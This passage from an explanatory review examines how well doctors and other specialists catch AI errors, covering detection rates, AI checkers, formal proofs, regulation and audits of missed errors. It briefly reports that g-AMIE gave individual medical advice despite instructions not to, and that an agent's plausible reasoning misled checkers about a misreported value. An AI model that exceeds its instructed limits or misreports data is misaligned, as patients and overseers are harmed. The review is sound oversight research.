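In the third experiment, participants who worked with the AI still made more errors than those who worked without it, even after reading the warning. Lack of knowledge hardly explains their mistakes, because they could see the cells and had a simple rule for classifying them, whereas a doctor checking a medical argument usually has no such rule.

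The copied bias can outlast the AI's help. In an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake when they later judged samples alone. If doctors react the same way, long use of a biased system could weaken the independent judgment they need to check it. Judging first would then protect them less, because their first answers would already contain the AI's errors.

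Warnings can also raise the detection rate without making anyone better at recognizing errors. Reader A in the earlier example caught 60% of wrong statements and objected to 10% of correct ones. If a warning lowered A's criterion (c) from 0.5 to 0 without changing sensitivity (d'), A would catch 78% of wrong statements but object to 22% of correct ones. In a text with 10 wrong statements and 190 correct ones, A would flag about 2 more errors and 23 more correct statements. That may be worthwhile if errors are dangerous and objections are quick to resolve.

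### Courses and practice

Courses on AI often teach how language models work, how they fail and why users should verify their output, but it is unclear whether this helps doctors find more errors. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and flawed advice still seemed to mislead them, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. None of the studies described here randomly assigned clinicians to take a course or not and then counted the errors they found.

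Knowing about a bias does not necessarily protect people from it. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught medical students strategies for avoiding biases in diagnosis. The training did not work, as they reported in the title of their paper, *Ineffectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Reduce Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning*. The students were not checking AI output, but they had to recognize when a strategy applied. Similarly, a doctor who knows that AI systems invent facts still has to recognize which sentences to suspect.

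Practice at finding planted errors might help more, because it trains doctors in the task itself. The sepsis review recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. Afterwards, an instructor could show each doctor the errors she missed. But none of the experiments described here compares doctors with and without such practice.

A useful trial would test doctors on new texts some weeks after training and count false alarms as well as detected errors. Errors would have to be as rare in the test as they are at work, because practice sessions need many errors to be efficient and doctors may search harder during them. The practice material would need to contain the kinds of errors the hospital's software makes, because doctors who have learned to notice invented medical tests may be no better at noticing wrongly expanded abbreviations.

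### The cost in time

Judging first takes time in every case, including the many in which the AI is right. Schlicker and colleagues mention longer diagnosis as a drawback but give no figures. They add that regular practice at independent diagnosis may preserve doctors' skills, though their experiment could not measure this. Doctors have noticed the extra time too. Bach and colleagues asked ophthalmologists in 2023 about measures against anchoring, and titled their paper "If I had all the time in the world".

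If a hospital asks a doctor to record her own diagnosis first but gives her no extra time, she has less time to check the AI's explanation. In the earlier example, she had 120 seconds to check 24 statements and a 20% chance of catching a given error. If recording her diagnosis takes 30 seconds, she has 90 seconds left and her chance falls to 15%. To make up for this, judging first would have to make her remaining checks a third more effective, for example by showing her which statements to doubt.

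The time needed to judge first also depends on what the AI produces. A doctor can write down a diagnosis in a few seconds, and she would have had to think of one anyway. Writing her own discharge summary before reading the AI's draft would take up most of the time the draft was supposed to save. For long documents, she could instead note the three or four facts that the text must contain, such as a changed dose or a pending test result, and then look for them in the draft. This might help her notice missing facts, but only those she remembered to write down.

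## How well specialists outside medicine check AI work

Specialists in other fields also miss many of the AI errors they are shown, though few studies have counted how many. The clearest count comes from education, where Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Participants caught 44% of the planted errors, within the range for clinicians (16% to 82%).

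### Ratings of teaching videos

Experts from universities in Taiwan watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored each one from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and how well the pacing suited the intended student. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement on another five-point scale, and could change their own score. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that they had moved some of its scores by at least two points.

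The analysis compared 26 altered scores with 80 correct ones, meaning scores within a point of the researchers' reference. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as an objection. The experts objected to 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. Since z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.10) is about −1.28:

d' = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

c = (0.15 + 1.28)/2 ≈ 0.7

These figures suggest that the experts missed many errors partly because they were reluctant to object, which the 44% alone does not show. If they had been equally sensitive but had no bias for or against objecting (c = 0), they would have caught about 71% of the errors and objected to about 29% of the correct scores. Under the same neutral criterion, the Chinese trainees who judged exam answers, with a d' of only 0.39, would have caught about 58% of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 42%.

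The criterion depends partly on which ratings the researchers counted as accepting a score. They counted a 3, the middle of the agreement scale, as acceptance, though an expert who chose it may have had doubts. Sensitivity depends much less on that choice. Using all five levels of agreement, Dong and colleagues calculate a 77% chance that an altered score gets a lower agreement rating than a correct one. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, this corresponds to a d' of about 1.0, close to the figure from the two rates.

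The experts caught larger errors more often. They objected to 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, a four-point error turns the worst score into the best or the reverse, and the experts still let 45% of these pass.

Errors in ordinary use may be harder to catch than those in the study, because the researchers dropped any planted error that a viewer could not verify from the video itself. In one case that did require outside knowledge, a biology video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they rated the video alone. Their expertise was in teaching, and not all of them knew the biology.

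The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score had been altered and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a faulty output without revising their ratings. Leaving a rating unchanged can be the right response. An expert who has given a video a 4 and then sees a false 1 from the AI should keep the 4. But a doctor who recognizes a false sentence in an AI-drafted note and leaves it there has made a mistake, because the sentence goes into the patient's record.

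A change towards the false score is a worse outcome. Dong and colleagues report that this happened in 17% of revised ratings, which would be about 11 of some 66 revisions. But they compare this figure with a rate for all ratings, revised or not. If the 17% is also a share of all ratings, about 53 of the 66 revisions moved towards the false score.

### Code review

Programmers have long checked each other's work. A developer who wants to change a shared program usually submits the proposed changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging. AI agents now submit pull requests too.

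Software developers say they review AI-written code changes more strictly than human ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% who would block a colleague's.

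Labeling a code revision as AI-written may affect developers' decisions less than it affects what they say. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed code and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was correct in some cases and wrong in others. The researchers also varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex, but the label had no clear effect.

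Difficulty therefore seems to make checking less effective in software, as it probably does in medicine. The experiment does not show how length affects checking, because length and complexity are different. A short function with many nested conditions can be harder to follow than a long list of simple instructions.

Labeling code as AI-written can make reviewers spend longer on it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners, with an average of seven years' experience, as they reviewed four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labeled as written by an AI tool. Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements did not change, which suggests that they read no more closely.

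Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they did not count how many of the faults participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The extra time may therefore have helped participants find faults, although people may also look longer at a line because they have already noticed something wrong with it.

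Reviewers can also get help from an AI that reviews the code first. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI-written reviews redirected the developers' attention. These reviews increased the number of minor problems the developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

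### What automated tests add

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In a fraction of a second, it can expose a fault that a reader has overlooked. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) measured how much tests help people judge AI-written code. For each of three small problems, 15 programmers, five from industry and ten from universities, had to pick the only correct program from up to five. They could run the programs.

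Each participant solved one problem without the tool's tests. For another, they first judged whether two AI-written tests expected the right result. For the third, they supplied the expected results themselves. In both cases with tests, the tool then removed any program that failed the tests.

| Help from the tool | Correct choices | Time per problem | Cognitive load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 s | 45.5 |
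| Tests to judge | 84% | 284 s | 28.0 |
| Tests to complete | 64% | 254 s | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in cognitive load were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to choose from, but probably only a small part, because removing one or two programs raises the chance of a lucky guess only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The remaining faulty programs had passed the tests, so participants still had to find their faults. A concrete example of what the program should do may have helped them.

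The tool still depends on someone knowing the right result. In one problem, participants had to find the smallest whole number missing from a list, counting from 0. When the tool presented the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0, everyone correctly accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. The tool then removes the correct program because that program fails the mistaken test.

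The problems were short exercises for beginners, and the faulty programs came from GPT-3.5. Current models rarely fail such exercises, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of tests than about the faults in these models' code.

Tests miss more errors in larger programs because they cover only the inputs somebody thought of, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) put AI-written changes into open-source projects, ran the projects' own tests, then inspected all 212 changes by hand and found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

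METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four developers who maintain software projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. According to The Decoder, about half of the requests that passed the automated tests would not have been good enough to merge.

The maintainers could also ask for revisions because the code was untidy or hard to maintain, so this result does not mean that half of the AI-written changes were wrong. Even among 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Some of the rest may have contained faults that earlier reviewers missed, and others may have been rejected as a matter of taste.

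### Experts who trusted the diagrams

People who use an AI system to query a database often have no test they can run to check its answer. They see the answer and the system's account of how it found it. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. People normally have to write a query in a specialized language to search it, but a language model can now write the query for them.

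In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched 14 practitioners use one such system, LinkQ. Eight rated themselves experts in knowledge graphs. LinkQ drew a diagram of each query, showed which step the AI was working on and put warning icons beside AI-written text. The researchers told all the participants that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, demonstrated a failure and included questions that LinkQ usually got wrong.

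Participants still often trusted LinkQ's wrong answers. The experts tended to believe a result if the structure of the query diagram matched the query they had in mind. One was certain of the answer before he had run the query. Some participants made excuses for answers that looked odd. When LinkQ reported that *Gladiator* had won the Academy Award for best picture in 2023, one participant thought the film was too old, but then supposed that its sequel might have won.

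Another participant used LinkQ to search for security flaws in Google Chrome, and it wrongly returned none. The participant decided that Chrome probably had none because it was so well supported. A diagram of the query can show how the AI searched, but it can't show what a correct search would have found.

Li and colleagues suspect that the diagrams caused much of the misplaced trust, and participants often cited them as a reason for believing an answer. But every participant had the diagrams, so the study had no comparison group. It also did not measure what share of wrong answers people accepted. Seven participants followed links to the original entries and five checked answers against related facts, while four accepted answers without further checks.

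Tables of evidence can also lead people to rely too much on AI answers. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) put errors into a system that answers questions about food and disease. One error reversed the meaning of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Five graduate students, only two of them in food science, relied too readily on the answers and the tables beside them.

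The researchers then built a version that shows the evidence before the answer. Six people with food-science experience used it and traced some discrepancies to the evidence. They could not notice a fact missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Both studies were small and descriptive, and neither gives a detection rate.

### Checks that specialists skip or cannot finish

Lawyers can check whether a court decision exists by searching a legal database for a few minutes, but they don't always do so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a federal court in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000.

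Such cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing. Invented citations are also the easiest kind of error to check. Deciding whether a real source supports the argument takes more work, as it does with medical studies. None of the experiments described here tested lawyers on either task.

Developers also admit to skipping checks. SRLabs, a security consultancy, cites a 2026 survey by the software company Sonar in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. Only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

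Other specialists start a check but cannot complete it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One thought an AI's criticism of a paper's code seemed correct but could not be certain because they had not read all the code. Another checked a criticism with an AI coding tool, which saves time but may repeat the first AI's mistake.

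Security analysts often get more alerts than they can read. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite an industry figure of 4,484 alerts per team per day, 83% of them false. Checking each for one minute would take about 75 working hours a day. Conklin and colleagues propose that a submarine's systems estimate how busy the crew is and hold back low-value alerts and AI explanations at busy times. They have not tested this on people, and they call their central claim a hypothesis.

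### Comparing the professions

Professions differ in whether anyone can establish the right answer, how much that costs, and how soon mistakes become apparent. Most entries in this table are descriptions of how the work is usually organized, not measurements.

| Field | Can someone establish the right answer? | Cost of checking | When a mistake shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Often for facts in the record, less often for a diagnosis | Seconds for a laboratory value, much longer for an argument | Hours to years later, or never |
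| Teaching videos | Yes for facts, but quality is a matter of judgment | Watching the video, sometimes more than once | Perhaps never |
| Software | Yes for specified results, less clearly for quality | Under a second for many tests, much longer for reading | On the first run, or years later |
| Law | Yes for whether a decision exists, less clearly for what it implies | Minutes for a citation, hours for an argument | When an opponent or judge looks |
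| Database questions | Yes, if the records are complete | A click for one fact, much longer for a complete list | When somebody relies on the answer |

The data support only part of the second column. The teaching experts often disagreed with one another, scoring 0.38 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In work like this, an AI error can look like a legitimate difference of opinion. A single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, but the detection results hardly changed when Dong and colleagues used the experts' blind ratings instead.

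Software has clearer answers when a specification determines the result. But the maintainers who rejected 32% of previously merged changes were also making judgments. For a programmer, checking a calculation may be more like a doctor checking a dose than like deciding whether a software design is sound.

The experiment with 15 programmers supports the idea that an easy check helps people find the right answer, but not all software is easy to check. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports on 3.52 million changes at a large technology company, where AI-written changes led to 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked approval. The AI's code may have contained more faults, or reviewers may have been stricter with it.

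The claim that programmers catch more AI errors than doctors because their checks take less effort would be conjecture. Testing it would require an experiment with errors of similar difficulty in both fields. The 44% figure from the teaching videos cannot be used as an estimate for software or law, because the errors and the tools for finding them are different.

The idea that specialists who see their mistakes sooner become better checkers is also conjecture. Even in software, it is hard to tell how quickly people discover an AI's mistakes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined what developers at one company did after merging a change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-labeled change than within a week of other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been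 busier in general. The results after two weeks were similar.

The AI-labeled changes may have been no more faulty than the rest. The study counted only fixes made by the same author within two weeks, so it may also have missed faults in these changes that appeared later or that other developers fixed. A reviewer can learn the same day that a program crashes on starting, but a security hole can stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

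## What can be added when one expert reader is not enough

The laws and professional rules covered here make a person responsible for catching an AI system's errors, but they do not set a minimum share of errors to catch or a minimum time to spend checking. If one reader misses too many errors, a hospital can add a second reader, an AI checker or a formal proof, or monitor the system and audit its output.

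### What the rules ask of the reader

The European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

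Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices, it will not apply until 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

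Awareness of automation bias may not help much on its own, since training medical students to avoid biases has failed to protect them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias.

In the United States, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth, which requires that the software be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. According to the National Law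 Review, the agency considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. The fourth criterion concerns the software's purpose and what it displays, so a product could meet it even if most doctors missed the product's errors.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license and discipline American physicians, calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The FSMB says doctors should be ready to justify following AI advice, and should document their reasons for departing from it and be ready to defend them. They must also check that AI-written records are accurate. If the system is too complex to explain, they should still offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its recommendation. Doctors can rarely do this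 reliably, because the AI's own explanation may leave out what drove the answer.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

Disagreeing with an AI system may make a doctor more likely to lose a malpractice suit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock trials by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, 78.7% did. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem, but Bettelheim does not give those percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

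The AI was right in both of these disagreements. A doctor who correctly overrules an AI seldom harms the patient, so she has little to fear from a jury. But she does not know who is right when she reads the scan, so she has a legal reason to order another test even if she believes the AI's warning is false. When the AI finds nothing, agreeing with it gives her some protection if both are wrong.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, although Bettelheim questions whether doctors can find the time. The American Medical Association wants others to share the responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association's brief assigns separate duties to physicians, AI developers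 and healthcare organizations.

### The time available

These duties can take far more time than an expert has. In the earlier example of a 24-statement explanation, a full check at 20 seconds per statement takes 8 minutes. A doctor who checks one such explanation for each of 20 patients a day would need 2 hours and 40 minutes, but at 2 minutes per patient, she has only 40 minutes.

Ashoo asks why a physician should use AI at all if verifying its answer means reading the studies and reaching her own conclusion. The physician could check some answers less thoroughly, but she would then miss some errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that rules for oversight describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

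### A second reader who misses different errors

A second reader helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose two doctors each miss 40% of the errors in AI-written notes. If their misses are independent, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 40%.

Most pairs probably fall between these extremes. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares that the two readers miss and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

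m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For the two doctors, this comes to 0.16 + 0.24ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 means that 28% of errors get past both.

Misses can be correlated even if the readers never influence each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each doctor misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. Each doctor misses 40% overall. But both doctors miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, so together they miss 25% of all errors, rather than the 16% expected if all errors were equally hard.

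A second reader also adds false alarms. If two doctors each object to 10% of correct statements and their mistakes are independent, 19% of correct statements will draw an objection from at least one of them, and somebody has to settle those objections.

The AI Act will require at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Working separately stops one person from swaying the other, but both see the same match and may find the same resemblance convincing.

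### Overlap between doctors and AI

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, apply the same reasoning to a doctor and a language model. They propose that a hospital have doctors diagnose a set of past cases without help, run the model on the same cases, and count how often each is wrong alone and how often both are wrong.

In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor alone is wrong in 80, the model alone in 60, and both in 15. The doctor is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, roughly half as many as in the example.

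The overlap matters because a doctor who would make the same mistake as the AI is unlikely to notice it. In the example, the doctor would have been wrong on 15 of the 75 cases the model got wrong (20%). She would have been right on the other 60, though she might still abandon her answer after seeing the model's.

Amoei and colleagues know of no such published count for a hospital's own cases, but they cite related evidence. In 2025, Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that two models' errors were more alike than a physician's and a model's. This suggests that an AI checks another AI's diagnosis less independently than a doctor does. But people and AI also have trouble with some of the same cases. In mammography, for instance, cancers that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for AI.

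Overlap can also grow if one reader sees the other's answer. In an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, an AI system's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% when it answered first. An AI that gives a second opinion should therefore not see the clinician's diagnosis before it answers.

The main drawback of this audit is the number of cases it needs. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times what would be expected if the errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, because smaller samples cannot rule out a larger overlap. Few hospitals could have experts settle the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases, and they would have to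 repeat the work after every major update to the model.

### AI checkers and omissions

An AI checker is a second model that reads a text, ideally with its source, and flags problems. It is cheaper than a second doctor and can read every note. Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on 495 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was correct, and the other had one fact removed, added or altered. The checkers also received the transcript of the consultation.

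The researchers measured how reliably each of eight checkers scored the flawed note below the correct one, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checker gets 1. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. None reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than correct notes. Rewording the instructions or letting several checkers vote did not solve the problem.

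Fox and colleagues suggest that the checkers do badly on omissions because an omission leaves nothing in the note to look up in the transcript. A checker that is asked "Is anything missing?" has no particular fact to search for. The researchers therefore had the AI first list the facts in the transcript, such as "allergic to penicillin", and then check whether the note contains each one.

They tested two versions of this method, one that checks the facts in separate steps and one that does everything in a single request to the model. The last two columns show sensitivity and the criterion, calculated from the published rates with the earlier formulas.

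| Method | Omissions detected | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The two methods are about equally sensitive, so the single request finds more omissions mainly because it flags notes more readily. It also costs about a tenth as much when each consultation produces one note. But the separate steps name the missing fact and its severity, so a doctor can quickly decide whether to add it.

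Both methods still miss most omissions, especially when the omitted fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding may be missing from the record of the physical examination while the conclusion still refers to it.

Even a weak checker can help if the doctor stays careful. If a doctor misses 40% of omissions and the single-request checker independently misses 63%, both miss about 25%. But the doctor may relax because she expects the checker to find the omissions. If she then misses more than about 63%, more omissions will get through than when she worked alone.

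### What an AI checker needs to see

Checkers without a source to compare against can do very badly, even on false statements. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models small enough for a hospital to run itself. They used pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one of the notes. The models saw one note at a time and had no transcript or patient record. To get a pair right, a model had to flag the wrong note and clear the correct one. Guessing would get about 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

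A model can do worse than guessing because it tends to give two nearly identical notes the same verdict. The models often identified the right sentence but flagged it as wrong in both notes. Common performance measures can hide this. The F1 score, for example, combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. On a balanced set of notes, a model that flags every note gets an F1 score of 0.67, even though it judges no pair correctly.

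In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) varied how much evidence the checker saw. Six models judged logs of AI agents that looked up results and proposed orders in a test version of a hospital's records. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in the logs, such as a dose ten times too high or an order without the required laboratory check. The table shows the results when the models had to examine each step. The two middle columns show how many percentage points more often the models flagged faulty logs than correct ones.

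| What the checker saw | Error left the final answer unchanged | Error changed the final answer | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| The same, with the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| The same, with the data it received | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| The same, with its reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

Checkers that saw only the final answer flagged about half of all records, whether or not the records contained an error. They would have seemed fairly useful to a hospital that counted only the errors they caught. Showing them the data from the patient's record reduced false alarms the most.

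The agent's reasoning did not help the checkers overall, and it made them worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a value, perhaps because a plausible account can mislead an AI reader as well as a human one.

The AI checkers, combined with a program that applied fixed rules to the full record, caught 97% of the planted errors. This figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because Ghafouri had used a rule-based program to select the correct records, and many of the planted errors broke the kinds of rules it checked. Such a program can check whether an agent looked up a patient's potassium level before ordering potassium, but it can't judge whether an unusual diagnosis follows from the evidence.

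### Formal proof checking

In mathematics and some kinds of software, a program can check every step of an argument. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A small core program does the checking, and fluent writing has no effect on it. The length of the proof matters much less, because no person has to read every step to know that it is valid.

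A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a hospital wants proof that its software never recommends too much of a drug, and the formal statement limits each dose to 1 gram. If the real limit is 1 gram a day, the proof can be correct and the software can still recommend too much, such as four 1-gram doses in a day.

The definitions can also contain mistakes. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which can't be negative. A rule that calculates a patient's weight change with natural numbers would therefore treat every weight loss as no change. If the assumptions contradict one another, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. The reader has to understand the statement, the assumptions and every definition they use, which requires training in the formal language. An AI system can translate the statement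 into ordinary words, but someone then has to check the translation.

Formal proof also requires exact definitions, which much of medicine lacks. A proof can show that dosing software follows its formula for every possible weight, but not that the formula suits a particular patient. In the catheterization case, no proof could show that the patient has cholesterol embolization syndrome, because the findings only make the diagnosis more or less likely.

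### Drafts for a physician to approve

A hospital can also have the AI prepare a case in a fixed format and require a physician's approval before anything reaches the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a version of the AMIE system from the cardiology trial. g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 text conversations and was instructed not to give individual medical advice. It then drafted a message to the patient and a note with separate sections for the patient's account, measurable findings, diagnosis and plan. An experienced physician could read the whole conversation beside the draft, edit any part, and approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

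This review took the physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but it still took more than half as long.

Independent physicians compared the drafts with the versions the overseeing physicians had edited, and judged that editing had improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in about 82% of cases, so there was room for improvement. The edits also brought no clear gain in accuracy or readability. Yet the overseeing physicians, who reviewed notes by clinicians as well as by g-AMIE, thought on average that 40% of the sections needed changes likely to matter clinically.

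Some of the apparent harm may have arisen because the overseers often cut the AI's justification for its diagnoses, and the raters may have preferred notes that included it. The overseers were also new to this way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study shows that the arrangement can save time, but it provides little evidence that the physician's approval made the diagnoses safer.

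A physician's approval also can't undo mistakes made during the conversation with the patient. The raters found that g-AMIE had given individual medical advice in 10% of conversations, before any physician was involved. It asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important. A physician might notice a missing question in the transcript, but she would need to contact the patient to get the answer.

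### Monitoring the whole system

In the heart-sound experiment, only one participant in eight reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. A hospital can detect such a decline without relying on individual doctors by regularly testing the AI on cases with known answers.

For example, suppose a hospital tests its AI on 20 such cases every week and investigates whenever the AI gets six or more wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks. If its accuracy falls to 60%, the next test has an 87% chance of revealing the problem. But if accuracy falls only to 80%, that chance is about 20%, so the hospital might take several weeks to notice. The test cases also have to resemble current patients, and the hospital must keep them out of the AI's training data.

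A model's errors can increasingly overlap with doctors' errors while its average accuracy still looks good. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift. In their example, the model is wrong in 75 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor would make an error in 15 of those. An update then reduces the model's errors to 60, but the doctor would make an error in 25 of them. The model is now more accurate overall, but it makes more of the errors that the doctor is least likely to catch. To detect this, the hospital has to keep collecting diagnoses that doctors make without the model. It also needs a named person with the authority to pause the tool.

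How often doctors agree with the AI is much easier to record but hard to interpret. Agreement may rise because the AI has improved or because the doctors have stopped checking.

Organizations can also monitor the people who oversee the AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. They recommend that organizations rotate people out of reviewing, train them to recognize fatigue and give them practice at doing the work themselves. They base their argument on earlier research and have not tested these measures. Fixed rotation may not be necessary for everyone, since the English breast-screening specialists detected cancers as well late in a session as early on.

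### Audits of missed errors

An audit can estimate how many errors get past the doctors. One method is to check both the AI draft and the signed version against the patient's record, as in the trial in the children's emergency department. This method uses real errors, but it is slow if they are rare. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, auditors have to check about 1,000 drafts to find ten.

The auditors will also miss some errors. Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many from the overlap between their findings. If they find n₁ and n₂ errors and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

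n₁n₂/m

If two auditors each find 60 errors and 36 are the same, the estimated total is 100. This assumes that their misses are independent. With the earlier mix of easy and hard errors, two auditors who each found 60 of 100 errors would have about 45 in common, and the estimate would be only 80. The hospital would then underestimate how many mistakes its software makes and overestimate the share its doctors catch.

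Alternatively, the hospital can plant known errors in ordinary drafts, much as Evans and colleagues slipped test mammograms into radiologists' normal workload. This directly measures the share of planted errors that doctors catch. If they catch 30 of 50, their detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. At one planted error per 100 drafts, reaching 50 errors would take 5,000 drafts. At one per ten, it would take only 500, but doctors might notice and read more carefully than usual.

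Planting errors in real patients' records is also risky. As soon as the doctor signs a draft, the software has to remove any planted errors she missed, before a nurse or pharmacist can act on them. Doctors should know in advance that such tests take place, but not which drafts contain an error. Each test also takes time that they could have spent looking for real errors.

Audits may also matter in court. Fewer of the mock jurors blamed the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. A hospital can give jurors the AI's error rate for its own patients only if someone has measured it.
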